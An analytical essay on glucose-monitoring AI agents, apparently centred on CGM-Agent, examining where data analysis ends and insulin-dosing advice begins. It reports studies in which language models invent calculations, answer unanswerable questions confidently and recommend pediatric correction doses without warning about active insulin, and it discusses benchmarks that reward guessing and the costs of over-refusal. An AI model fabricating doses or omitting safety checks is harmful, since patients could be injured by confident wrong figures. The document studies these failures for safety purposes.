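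Random assignment deals with this problem. The person could eat the same breakfast for two weeks and toss a coin each morning to decide when to take the insulin. That would produce much better evidence, but an agent that proposed it would be advising the person to change their treatment. The most useful additional data for this question may only come from an experiment that needs clinical oversight. Without that data, the agent can describe the pattern and list possible causes, but it shouldn't choose one.

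### "How does exercise affect my TIR?"

The proxy for this question assumes that the user usually exercises from 5 to 7 p.m. and compares time in range during those hours with the rest of the day. A proxy question is a deliberate form of what Sosa and Betancourt call "target substitution", which means replacing a difficult question with a different one that is easier to compute.

Suppose time in range is 85% between 5 and 7 p.m., when the user usually exercises, and 60% for the rest of the day. Exercise appears to add 25 percentage points. But if time in range for the same two hours on rest days is 84%, nearly all of the difference comes from the time of day. It would be better to compare those hours on days with and without a workout, and the user would only need to list the workout days. That still wouldn't isolate the effect of exercise, since people may eat or dose differently on those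 days. It would also miss any effect after 7 p.m., which matters because exercise can lower glucose for hours afterwards. Someone who trusted the 25 points might take less insulin before a workout than they need.

Other proxies in the benchmark have similar problems:

- **Meal times.** The agent looks for rapid rises in glucose. A rise can also follow a glass of juice taken to treat a low, and a user who sees it labelled as a meal might think they missed a bolus.
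- **The menstrual cycle.** Averaging a whole cycle into one 24-hour plot removes the week-to-week change that the user asked about, so a useful answer needs a separate plot for each phase.

Cui and colleagues intend these answers to prompt reflection, and they describe the results as correlations that don't establish a cause. The published prompt for the Response Generator only partly reflects this. Its sample wording presents the chosen hours as the answer to the question about exercise, and the prompt includes no instruction to warn that the results don't establish a cause.

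### "What was my glucose after my last five 4-unit doses?"

This kind of question is purely descriptive, and the pilot's functions can answer it, but it also takes the user very close to a dosing decision.

Suppose glucose fell by 95, 20, 70, 10 and 105 mg/dL in the two hours after the five 4-unit doses. The average fall is 60 mg/dL, so a user who is now at 170 could infer that 4 units will bring them to 110. But if their glucose falls by 105 again, they will reach 65, which is hypoglycaemia. Food, exercise and insulin on board may have differed across the five occasions, so the average fall does not measure the effect of 4 units.

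Refusing to read out someone's own records would be hard to justify, but the form of the answer matters more. Listing the five results separately, each with its starting glucose and any food or other insulin in the log, would show variation that a single average would hide. If the agent then divided the 60 mg/dL drop by 4 units and reported that each unit lowers glucose by 15 mg/dL, it would have moved from describing the past to supplying a number for the next dose.

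### "How does this drug work?"

An agent needs a reliable drug reference to answer a general question about a drug. More glucose readings, insulin logs or food records would not help, because the answer doesn't depend on personal data. CGM-Agent has no such reference and declines these questions, including the one about Mounjaro.

Other designers place the boundary elsewhere. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.1 that answers questions about medication and treatment using guideline excerpts. The agent can explain a drug, but its developers told it to avoid directive or individualised advice, such as starting a drug, adjusting a dose or changing a regimen.

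Information about a drug easily turns into a suggestion about a person. Six UK diabetes clinicians rated the agent's answers for 12 invented patients whose glucose traces came from real people. They left 23 comments on answers they had flagged for safety, and 13 of these concerned eligibility for GLP-1 drugs under the National Health Service's body-mass criteria. A GLP-1 drug works the same way for everyone, but whether a particular patient can have one depends on their weight and on local rules. A reference library also doesn't ensure that the agent's answers rely on it. In an audit of 24 answers, nine were only weakly connected, or not clearly connected, to the retrieved text.

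### If every number can affect treatment

A critic could accept these distinctions and still deny any boundary between analysis and advice, because people look at glucose data largely to decide what to do. The American Diabetes Association describes time below and above range as useful for adjusting insulin doses, and its goals serve to guide changes in therapy. Cui and colleagues themselves write that CGM data could inform medication adjustments, and some existing glucose reports already include medication considerations. On this view, telling an older adult that 2% of their readings were low, against a limit of 1%, is treatment advice that omits only the explicit recommendation.

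The critic is right that description can do harm, but the line between analysis and advice can depend on what the agent has to supply rather than on whether the information influences treatment. To report that 2% of readings were low, the agent needs the readings and a threshold. To recommend a smaller evening dose, it also has to rule out a false low from the sensor, settle on a cause, predict the effect of the change and accept the risk of higher glucose. The two claims can be wrong in different ways, even if both lead the person to take less insulin.

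The line between data analysis and medical advice can be useful without being sharp. Hernán and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their categories "are not always sharp" but keep the categories because each task needs different data and assumptions. For a glucose agent, the line is useful if it clearly separates requests for a dose from requests for an average. Designers can then give the cases in between more care, for example by splitting a question into parts. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also have to draw a line somewhere.

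CGM-Agent's habit of adding brief clinical context is a good test of this reply. Suppose it reports that 2% of readings were below 70 mg/dL and then adds one of these illustrative sentences:

| Added sentence | What the agent is now doing |
|---|---|
| "The usual goal for adults is under 4%." | Comparing with a published goal |
| "Guidelines advise changing treatment if an older adult is above 1%." | Repeating a published recommendation that may apply to this user |
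| "Overnight lows often come from too much basal insulin." | Suggesting a cause |
| "Try a smaller dose this evening." | Recommending a treatment change |

Suggesting a smaller dose is clearly advice, and the comparison with the 4% goal is clearly analysis. The guideline sentence is harder to classify because, although it is accurate, an older user could reasonably take it as an instruction to cut their insulin. The distinction between analysis and advice doesn't settle that case, but it still helps identify the sentence that needs the most care.

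The test also reveals two weaknesses in the agent. First, a permitted sentence can mislead. For example, "under 4%" would reassure an 80-year-old whose limit is 1%. Second, CGM-Agent screens only the question. "What was my time below range?" passes the Input Processor as answerable, and the published prompts contain no later check that would stop the Response Generator from adding a cause or a dose suggestion. A sensible rule would let the reply name a published goal and the people it applies to, and would treat any sentence about causes or treatment as if the user had asked for it.

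### Why Cui and colleagues avoid dosing suggestions

In their ethical statement, Cui and colleagues say their system is for looking back and reflecting. For safety, they "deliberately avoid generating behavioral suggestions", such as insulin dose adjustments, that could be dangerous without professional oversight. They leave safe, clinically validated recommendations to future work.

The need for oversight is a stronger reason to decline such questions than their being out of scope for a retrospective tool. Scope is a design choice, and the pilot widened it by adding a few functions, but the need for oversight remains however many logs the agent can read. This reason also allows that the agent could give treatment advice later, with clinical validation.

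The statement describes an intention, but the paper doesn't test whether the replies fulfil it. Cui and colleagues measured the length and reading level of all 1,710 replies to the user-derived questions and presented a few examples. They did not report how many replies made suggestions about treatment or behaviour.

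## Why is a refusal safer than an invented calculation?

A language model can answer a dosing question with a number that it presents as a result from the user's data, even though the data cannot yield one. Cui and colleagues call this a hallucinated calculation. The case for declining is that the same glucose readings are compatible with very different doses, and a wrong dose can harm the person far more than no answer would.

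### One glucose trace, two doses

Suppose the sensor shows glucose falling by 100 mg/dL in the hours after a correction dose, with no food in between. With these readings, the person's insulin sensitivity could be 50 mg/dL per unit, if they took 2 units, or 25, if they took 4.

The next day the person is at 250 mg/dL and wants to reach 120, a drop of 130. With a sensitivity of 50 they need 130 ÷ 50 = 2.6 units, and with a sensitivity of 25 they need 5.2. By Sosa and Betancourt's condition, the glucose record doesn't identify the dose, because two people with identical readings need different doses.

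Taking too much is more dangerous than taking too little. Someone who needs 5.2 units but takes 2.6 ends up at 185 mg/dL, which is still high but leaves time to correct it. Taking 5.2 units when only 2.6 are needed would lower glucose by 260 mg/dL, more than the starting level of 250. Real glucose wouldn't keep falling in a straight line that far, but the person would be in serious danger long before the estimate became inaccurate. Even a dose halfway between the two, 3.9 units, would take the more sensitive person to 55 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia.

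Even if an agent knows the insulin dose, it can't work out a person's insulin sensitivity from a fall in glucose without also knowing what they ate. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, so that each gram raises glucose by 5 mg/dL. A fall of 100 mg/dL then fits 2 units with no food, 3 units with 10 grams, or 4 units with 20 grams. An agent that knew about the 4 units but not the 20 grams would calculate a sensitivity of 25 mg/dL per unit and double the next correction dose. Connecting an insulin log without a food log could therefore lead the agent to give a confident wrong answer where it would otherwise have refused.

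Clinicians use facts about the patient to choose an insulin dose. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*, a Brazilian Diabetes Society statement, gives a hospital scale in which a reading of 221 to 260 mg/dL calls for 1 extra unit of insulin in an insulin-sensitive patient, 3 in a typical one and 6 in a resistant one. The sensitive group includes frail people and those with kidney, liver or heart failure. Clinicians also commonly start from the person's total daily insulin. *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* describes an app, designed for patients in Iraq, that uses this total to calculate both the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor (another name for insulin sensitivity). A glucose trace doesn't include the patient's diagnosis or total daily insulin.

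### What the bolus formula needs

The usual formula for a dose of rapid-acting insulin adds a term for food to a term for high glucose and subtracts the insulin that is still working:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ sensitivity − insulin on board

The sensor records only one of the six inputs, the current glucose. This example shows the arithmetic and is not dosing guidance. A person who isn't eating has a glucose of 250 mg/dL, a target of 120, a sensitivity of 50 and 2 units of insulin still active. The formula gives 0 + 130 ÷ 50 − 2 = 0.6 units.

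Without the last term, insulin on board, the answer is 2.6 units. Added to the 2 units already on board, that makes 4.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 230 mg/dL, from 250 towards 20. The reading of 250 is the same whether the person has 2 units on board or none. Even a flat trace doesn't rule out active insulin, because food that is still being absorbed can mask its effect. In tests reported in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (Healey, Lee and colleagues, 2026), language models often recommended a correction dose without an adequate warning about insulin on board.

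Insulin on board is an estimate. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* assumes that a dose wears off in a straight line over a period the user sets. If that period is 4 hours, a 10-unit bolus from 2 hours ago leaves 5 units. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* describes another pump that accepts settings from 2 to 8 hours and leaves basal insulin out of the estimate. Under the straight-line rule, the same bolus would leave 0 units at the 2-hour setting and 7.5 units at the 8-hour setting. Even with a complete insulin log, the agent would have to assume how long insulin lasts in this person.

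The formula also has more than one version. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for a diabetes-care system, subtracts insulin on board from the whole dose, while the tubeless pump subtracts it only from the correction. For someone at their target glucose who has 2 units on board and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate at a ratio of 10 grams per unit, AIDCare's version gives 4 units and the pump's gives 6. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* omits insulin on board, which is reasonable because its simulated injections are far apart. A model that used this shorter formula for someone who had injected an hour ago would give the wrong dose even if its arithmetic were correct.

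Hospitals can avoid some of this by waiting. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* advises giving rapid-acting correction insulin only if more than three hours have passed since the last rapid-acting dose. Even that simple rule requires knowing the time of the last dose. AIDCare adds other protections. Clinicians set and lock the carbohydrate ratio and the sensitivity, and the program never suggests a dose below zero or above a fixed maximum. A language model that makes up a sensitivity bypasses all of these protections.

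### Why an invented number misleads more than vague prose

"You may need a little more insulin" is poor advice, but it leaves the person to work out how much, and many would check their own ratios, use a pump's calculator or ask a nurse. "Take 2.6 units" removes that step. The decimal place makes the dose look calculated, and the division may well be correct. The error is in the insulin sensitivity of 50, which the model assumed and may not have mentioned.

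The agent's correct figures make an invented one more believable. Someone who has found that its weekly averages match those in their glucose app has good reason to trust the next number. But code calculates the averages, and CGM-Agent has no function that calculates a dose, so the language model would have to invent one. The Response Generator is prompted to support its claims with specific numbers from the results, so an invented dose could appear in the same paragraph as a correct time in range, with nothing to distinguish them.

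Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, studied this problem in agents that answer questions by writing database queries over hospital records. An agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave an answer to a third of the questions that the database could not answer. In one example, an agent's query runs and the agent returns a real value from the database as its answer, but the value comes from a hospital admissions field unrelated to the question. Song and colleagues note that wrong answers are worded as confidently as right ones, and that clinicians can rarely check the query behind them.

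A person with diabetes is even less able to check a dose the agent gives. They can check a time in range against the chart in their app, but to check a dose before taking it, they would need to know their insulin sensitivity and insulin on board, and anyone who knows both could calculate the dose without the agent. Checking it afterwards means waiting hours for the insulin to act.

CGM-Agent has a partial safeguard in the Analytical Agent, the layer that runs the functions. If a requested value needs insulin, food or sleep logs, the prompt instructs the model to return −1 and not to invent anything. A negative insulin total is obviously impossible, whereas a zero could be mistaken for "no insulin taken". But the rule covers only missing logs and does not apply to the Response Generator, which writes the final reply.

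Vague advice can also hurt people. Someone who reads "take some extra insulin" may double a dose they took an hour ago. Instead of inventing a number, the agent can say that it can't work out a dose and name the missing information, such as the person's insulin sensitivity and the time of their last injection.

### Drug effects and prognosis

Glucose readings alone also can't show what effect a drug has had. If someone's carbohydrate ratio changes on Mounjaro and they adjust their mealtime insulin to match, their glucose curve after lunch can look the same as before. The curve can also flatten only because they are eating smaller lunches, even if the ratio hasn't changed. An agent that reported "your ratio has risen to 13" from glucose alone would be inventing the figure.

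If mean glucose drops from 180 to 150 mg/dL after a person starts a drug, the readings show the total change but not how much the drug lowered it. The drug may account for all 30 points. It may also account for 10, with the other 20 due to eating less, or for 40, partly offset by a cut in insulin.

An invented prognosis is even harder to check than an invented dose. "Your ratio will return to 10 within six months" sounds like a finding, but nobody can test it until six months have passed. An invented prognosis is no more likely to be right than an invented correction dose, but it is less dangerous because a mistake usually acts more slowly and a clinician has more chances to catch it.

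### When is an answer worth the risk?

A simple calculation shows when an agent should answer. Let p be the probability that its answer is right, b the benefit of a right answer, h the harm of a wrong one and c the cost of refusing. Answering is worth pb − (1 − p)h on average, and refusing is worth −c. Answering is better when

pb − (1 − p)h > −c, which rearranges to p > (h − c) ÷ (h + b).

The values below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a glucose agent.

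| Benefit (b) | Harm (h) | Cost of refusing (c) | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0.59 |

A harm of 2 might suit a question about last week's average, where a mistake is mostly a nuisance. A harm of 50 is closer to right for a question about a correction dose. Insulin has a narrow therapeutic range, as *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* notes, so the gap between a dose that works and one that injures is small. CGM-Agent's best value accuracy on real users' questions was 88%. Treated as a rough probability of being right, that is well above 0.50 but well short of 0.97, so an agent could be accurate enough to report averages but not to suggest doses.

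The last row of the table changes only the harm assigned to refusing, and the threshold drops from 0.97 to 0.59. A value of 20 might describe someone whose glucose is high and who can't reach a clinician. The argument for refusal therefore depends on how harmful refusing is, and the danger of insulin alone doesn't justify always declining. If refusing were as harmful as a wrong answer, the threshold would be zero and even a wild guess would be worth giving.

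If sensitivities of 50 and 25 are equally likely for the glucose trace that fits both, the agent can do no better than p = 0.5, however fluent its reply. With b = 1 and h = 50, a guess is worthwhile only if the harm from refusing, c, exceeds 24.5, about half the harm of a wrong dose. Real uncertainty covers more than two values, which usually lowers p further. The agent can also reduce c by telling the person where to find the missing figure or whom to call.

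The calculation treats every answer as either right or wrong, but if the correct dose is 2.6 units, an answer of 2.7 is harmless and 5.2 is dangerous. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) acknowledges the same simplification in its own scoring proposal. A fuller version would weigh the harm of each possible dose by its probability. For insulin it would probably favour caution, because taking too much is usually more urgent than taking too little by the same amount.

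### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule for character recognition in papers from 1957 and 1970. A machine that misreads a digit may do more damage than one that passes the page to a person, so Chow let the machine decline to answer, which is now called the reject option. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the modern form. The penalty is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a mistake and c for a rejection, and the machine should reject whenever its most probable label has a probability of 1 − c or less. If c is 0.1, it should give a label only when that probability is above 0.9. This is the threshold from the previous calculation with b = 0 and h = 1.

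Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey the field in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* and separate two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't recover the right answer from its inputs, for example because they omit something that matters. They note that more training data doesn't solve this second problem. A dosing question put to a glucose-only agent is a clear case of it, since a model trained on a million glucose traces could still not determine how many units this person took.

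Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are true, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn against applying it directly to estimated ones. Song and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate from an agent's working whether its answer was right. For an agent running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, 44% of the delivered answers received a raw score of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were correct. The scores were much more accurate after the researchers recalibrated them against past results. A threshold of 0.97 allows so few errors that overconfident estimates would let through too many wrong answers.

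A designer can avoid estimating p for each dose by screening questions before any analysis runs. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector, and the Input Processor in CGM-Agent works this way. This design makes the reason for a refusal easy to see, but the screen can't use information that appears later, such as a failed function call. Song and colleagues used both an early screen and a check on the finished answer. The final check produced nearly all of the improvement, because only 3% of their questions were unanswerable. When they reweighted the results so that a third of the questions were unanswerable, close to the 30% among CGM-Agent's user-derived questions, the screen accounted for about half of the gain with GPT-4o.

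### Scoring wrong answers more harshly than refusals

Most benchmarks give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the terms used above, h and c are both zero, so the threshold is zero and the best strategy is always to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older benchmarks and adds that the incentive carries over into the model when developers also train on the benchmark. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, likewise argue that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

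*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and telling it how answers are scored. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is 9 points when t = 0.9. Some university entrance exams, including India's JEE and NEET, also deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing.

Researchers who work on health records have gone further and built the penalty into the main score. *TrustSQL* (2024) introduced a reliability score that subtracts a chosen number of points for each mistake, set as the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit of a right one. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition judged by this score, with 1,167 test questions, 233 of them unanswerable. A correct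 answer or a correct refusal earned 1 point, and refusing an answerable question earned 0. Any wrong answer, including any attempt at an unanswerable question, lost 10 points on the main measure. The scores below are percentages for three of the eight teams and for a system that refuses everything.

| Entry | No penalty | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 1,167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST (winner) | 88.17 | 81.32 | −711.83 |
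| LTRC-IIITH | 66.84 | 43.70 | −2,633.16 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.21 | 36.08 | −1,946.79 |
| Refuse everything | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

The differences between the columns show that the winner made 8 mistakes, LTRC-IIITH 27 and Saama 20. Saama overtakes LTRC-IIITH when the penalty rises from 10 to 1,167 because it made fewer mistakes. Under the harshest penalty, all eight teams scored below the system that refuses everything. That penalty is deliberately extreme, since a single mistake outweighs all the successes combined. With a penalty of 50, the winner would still score about 54, and refusing everything would beat it only above a penalty of about 99. A high penalty for mistakes therefore doesn't rule out answering, provided that the system makes very few.

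Song and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent that was wrong in 46% of the answers it delivered. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, it averaged −3.02 points per question, against +0.03 for refusing everything. At that penalty, their classifiers withheld nearly every answer, which raised the score to +0.03. With a penalty of 1, they withheld far fewer, and the score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. Newer models should do better, but a better model can't improve an agent's odds on a dosing question if the agent has no insulin data.

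A weakness of these schemes is that they don't penalize refusing an answerable question. If the competition had deducted half a point for each such refusal, refusing everything would have scored −20 instead of 20. *IatroBench* (2026) addresses this for medical advice by scoring the harm of leaving out what a person needs separately from the harm of telling them something false.

Cui and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for the decision to answer or decline, without penalty weights. Their accuracy measure treats accepting a question about insulin dosing and declining a question about last week's average as equal errors. A penalty-based score for a glucose agent would penalize both, but it would penalize accepting the dosing question much more heavily.

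## How good is the treatment advice that language models give?

Whether an agent should answer a dosing question depends partly on how often its answer would be right. Studies of treatment advice from language models report very different success rates, largely because the models had different amounts of information. Models do well on cases that contain every relevant fact, but much worse when something important is missing. An agent that has only glucose readings is always missing something important when it gets a dosing question.

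### Cases with all the facts supplied

Good models can easily calculate doses. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Claude 3.0 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, scored 100 on calculations of children's doses, while nurses averaged 93. A much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, scored 66.

Models also match or beat physicians on some tests of clinical reasoning. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that Brodeur and colleagues found that a model built for step-by-step reasoning outperformed physicians on several tests of diagnosis and treatment decisions, including some with real emergency department cases. It also cites a randomised trial in which a model working alone diagnosed more accurately than physicians did, although access to the model did not make the physicians more accurate. *Discrepancy between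 medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared three models with physicians on prenatal diagnosis. The models scored higher overall than an attending physician but lower than a chief physician on the questions that required reasoning. With only one physician at each level, the comparison is weak evidence about physicians in general.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and choosing treatment, and worst at listing the possible diagnoses. Given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, they failed to suggest the right set of possibilities more than 80% of the time (The New Daily, 2026). Accuracy rose above 90% once the researchers added examination findings and laboratory results. Part of that rise is probably due to the change of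 task, since naming one diagnosis from full results is easier than listing every plausible one at the start.

These results are good evidence that a model can reason through a treatment decision when somebody has already collected the facts and written them into the case. A person who asks a glucose agent about a correction dose has usually not done that.

### Counting carbohydrate

Calculating a mealtime bolus requires the grams of carbohydrate in the meal, which a model can estimate from a description of the food without any data about the person. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) compared four chatbots' estimates for 124 meal descriptions with values that two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist had agreed on. The study used the chatbot versions available in October and November 2025. In the table,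 "large meals" are those with more than 50 grams of carbohydrate.

| Chatbot | Average error, all meals | Meals within 10 g | Large meals off by more than 10 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.0 | 2.7 g | 98.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 g | 91.1% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.5 g | 89.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.0 g | 88.7% | 45.8% |

Only ChatGPT met the study's main criterion, a mean within 5% of the clinicians' mean. This is a weak test for someone dosing for a single meal, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average. Gemini and DeepSeek met a looser 10% criterion but were still off by more than 10 grams on almost 30% of large meals. Judging by the percentages, only 24 meals were this large, so the figures in the last column are imprecise.

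Zagaroli and colleagues also converted the errors into theoretical insulin doses, assuming that one unit covers 8, 10 or 15 grams of carbohydrate. ChatGPT had the smallest average dose error at every ratio. Claude's average error on large meals was 18.5 grams, or 1.85 units at 10 grams per unit. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that is a difference of about 93 mg/dL. ChatGPT's error of 4 grams comes to 0.4 units, or 20 mg/dL.

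Gemini and DeepSeek mostly underestimated large meals, which leads to too little insulin and high glucose. Claude made larger errors in both directions, and its estimates would in theory have led to a sizeable insulin overdose for the highest share of large meals.

All of this depends on descriptions such as "80 g of whole wheat pasta with 10 g of olive oil", but few people weigh their oil. If someone types "a bowl of pasta", the model has to guess the portion, and even a stated weight is ambiguous if it doesn't say whether the pasta is raw or cooked. The UK diabetes technology network DTN-UK warns that general-purpose models give widely varying carbohydrate estimates from photographs. It accepts that the models may help with a first estimate and with spotting patterns in glucose data, but says they cannot safely recommend insulin doses.

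### Treatment plans from hospital records

In *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models*, He, Zhang and Li (2026) took three small open models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, and trained them further on outpatient records from West China Hospital in Chengdu. The models learned to use a patient's age, sex, diagnosis, main complaint and history to produce what the doctor had ordered, including tests, drugs and advice.

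Five endocrinologists rated 300 recommendations on a scale of 1 to 5. The retrained models averaged between 4.3 and 4.7 for the accuracy of their medication advice, while the original versions averaged just under 3. However, for 32 of the 300 recommendations (10.7%), at least one endocrinologist saw a potential risk, such as stepping up treatment inappropriately.

The 10.7% figure is more worrying the more the raters agreed, but He and colleagues don't report how far they did. If the five flagged recommendations independently, each needed to flag only a little over 2% for the combined total to reach 10.7%. If they all flagged the same 32, the case against the models is much stronger. Either way, models can get high average ratings and still make a substantial number of recommendations that a specialist would want to stop. The system is meant for doctors, who can stop them, but a patient using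 an agent at home usually can't.

Agreement with a doctor's prescription is weak evidence that a model worked out the dose. In one published example, the best of the retrained models recommended 11 units of insulin once a day for a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids at a follow-up visit, exactly what his doctor had prescribed. The input shown contains no glucose value, weight or earlier dose, so nothing in it favours 11 units over 8 or 20. The model may have drawn on other hospital data or reproduced a prescription from its training records. It also omitted the statin that the doctor had prescribed.

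The independent diabetes blog Diabettech found a similar gap in larger models. For *Five AI models, three users, one finding*, it gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a week of glucose readings and hourly device summaries from each of three people, and asked the models to propose insulin settings. The proposals followed textbook values instead of the data, even though one person needed roughly twice as much insulin as the others for the same correction or the same amount of carbohydrate. In another Diabettech test, 96.8% to 100% of the figures that models quoted from a 14-day record were in it. These tests involve very few people, but they suggest that a model can quote someone's record almost perfectly and still not use it to choose their settings.

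None of these studies shows whether patients do better with a model's advice. Kishore and Navaneethan reviewed literature up to December 2025 and found no randomised evaluation of a large general-purpose model in diabetes care.

### High glucose in a child, with no insulin history

*DM-Bench* (2025) notes that most earlier diabetes benchmarks cover clinicians' tasks, such as diagnosis and summarising reports. The insulin-on-board study by Healey and colleagues instead examines an everyday question that a family might ask, which makes it the closest match to a glucose-only agent's situation.

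In each of the study's 120 baseline prompts, a caregiver gives a child's current glucose and asks what to do right away. The researchers combined six glucose values, from 250 to 400 mg/dL, with 20 descriptions of a child with type 1 diabetes. The descriptions varied in the child's age (2 to 17), the child's sex and the wording of the diagnosis. The baseline prompts left out when the child last ate, when they last had insulin and how they took it. The researchers also made four longer versions of each baseline prompt, each with a different phrase about these details, which brought the total to 600 prompts.

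Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 600 prompts through an API, the interface that software developers use. The researchers also tried 50 of the baseline prompts in the public Claude and ChatGPT chat interfaces.

The researchers counted a response as a potential safety failure if it recommended an immediate correction dose without an adequate warning about insulin still active from earlier doses. A warning not to give another dose too soon after this one did not count as adequate, because the danger might come from a dose the child had taken an hour earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified the responses, and a human annotator checked 100 of the API responses and all 100 from the chat interfaces. Agreement was high on the overall verdict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce), but lower on whether a warning was adequate, at 0.74.

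On the baseline prompts, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, accessed through the API, had the lowest failure rate, at 34.2%. About one in three of its responses advised giving insulin now without telling the caregiver to allow for insulin the child already had. The failure rate was 58% for the Claude chat interface (confidence interval 44% to 72%) and 98% for the ChatGPT chat interface, or 49 of 50 responses.

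### What changed when the prompt mentioned insulin

The added phrases made a large difference. When the prompt included the detail that the child was on a basal-bolus regimen, the failure rate was 38.3% or lower for all four API models. When it included a recent bolus or meal, the models were less likely to recommend an immediate correction, and failures became very rare.

The models had learned to account for recent insulin, since mentioning it changed their advice, but their answers often didn't mention it unless the question did. This is a safety concern because a caregiver who mentions the last bolus is probably already thinking about it, but one who has forgotten it, or doesn't know that another adult gave it, is more likely to leave it out and get the worse advice.

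Failures fell partly because warnings improved and partly because models more often recommended no correction dose. Under the study's definition, a response that recommends no correction can't count as a failure. Withholding a correction is often right soon after a bolus, but the study did not measure whether models ever withheld insulin that a child needed.

The effect of the basal-bolus phrase is harder to explain. Many pumps calculate insulin on board automatically, but people who inject usually have no such help, so a warning is more useful to them. The models' answers may reflect this difference, or any phrase about insulin doses may make a warning about them more likely. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

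Healey and colleagues conclude that a system for patients should verify recent insulin before it offers correction-dose advice. CGM-Agent has a longer glucose history than the single reading in the prompts, and a steep rise might suggest a meal, but it has no insulin data. The baseline results are therefore a reasonable warning of what its language model could write if the Input Processor let a correction-dose question through. The results with added context show what might improve if the user stated the last dose.

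The study is limited because the researchers wrote the prompts, and real caregivers may ask differently, attach their logs or ignore the advice. Many children also have a care plan that sets out how often to give insulin, which might stop a caregiver from repeating a dose too soon. The 98% is the share of responses that omitted a safety check, and not all of those would necessarily have hurt a child. For example, a child at 300 mg/dL with no insulin on board may well need a correction, and the missing warning would then do no harm.

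### Bare questions in the rest of medicine

Missing context makes chatbot advice unsafe well beyond diabetes. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues tested four chatbots from late 2024 on 222 questions about general medicine, women's health and paediatrics, drawn from search-engine suggestions (*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026). The chatbots received each question without a medical record or further instructions.

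Physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and marked an answer unsafe if following any part of it could harm someone. They marked 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of answers were problematic, a broader category that includes missing information and poor writing. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient.

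When asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Gemini suggested eating more potassium-rich food, which is reasonable for many people but can cause a dangerous build-up of potassium in someone with kidney disease.

Draelos and colleagues had only one physician rate each answer. They also did not ask physicians to answer the same questions, so the study can't show whether a doctor given only the question would do better. A doctor would normally have the patient's record or could ask for more information. The chatbots tested are also old, and the questions were not about insulin dosing, so the 5% and 13% are not estimates for a current glucose agent.

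Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026) describes a collection of 11,000 real health-related conversations in which some answers were technically correct but unsafe because they missed medical context. People's questions were often emotional or leading, unlike those in medical exams.

In *Natural Language AI Models and Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, Voiculescu, Darvasi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 common questions from families about childhood diabetes. A team of clinicians, diabetes educators and a parent found the answers mostly accurate and easy to understand. Most answers also advised staying in touch with the child's care provider. But some were too general to act on safely. For example, GPT-4 did not mention that the amount of carbohydrate needed to treat low glucose depends on the child's weight. According to the team, 15 grams would push a 20-kilogram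 child's glucose too high, while 5 grams would not be enough for an adolescent.

### When high glucose is an emergency

Advice can also make high glucose seem less urgent than it is. Without enough insulin, the body breaks down fat for energy and produces acids called ketones. A dangerous build-up of ketones, called diabetic ketoacidosis, needs emergency treatment. Voiculescu and colleagues noted that GPT-4's advice on high glucose left out home ketone testing, which helps a family judge this risk.

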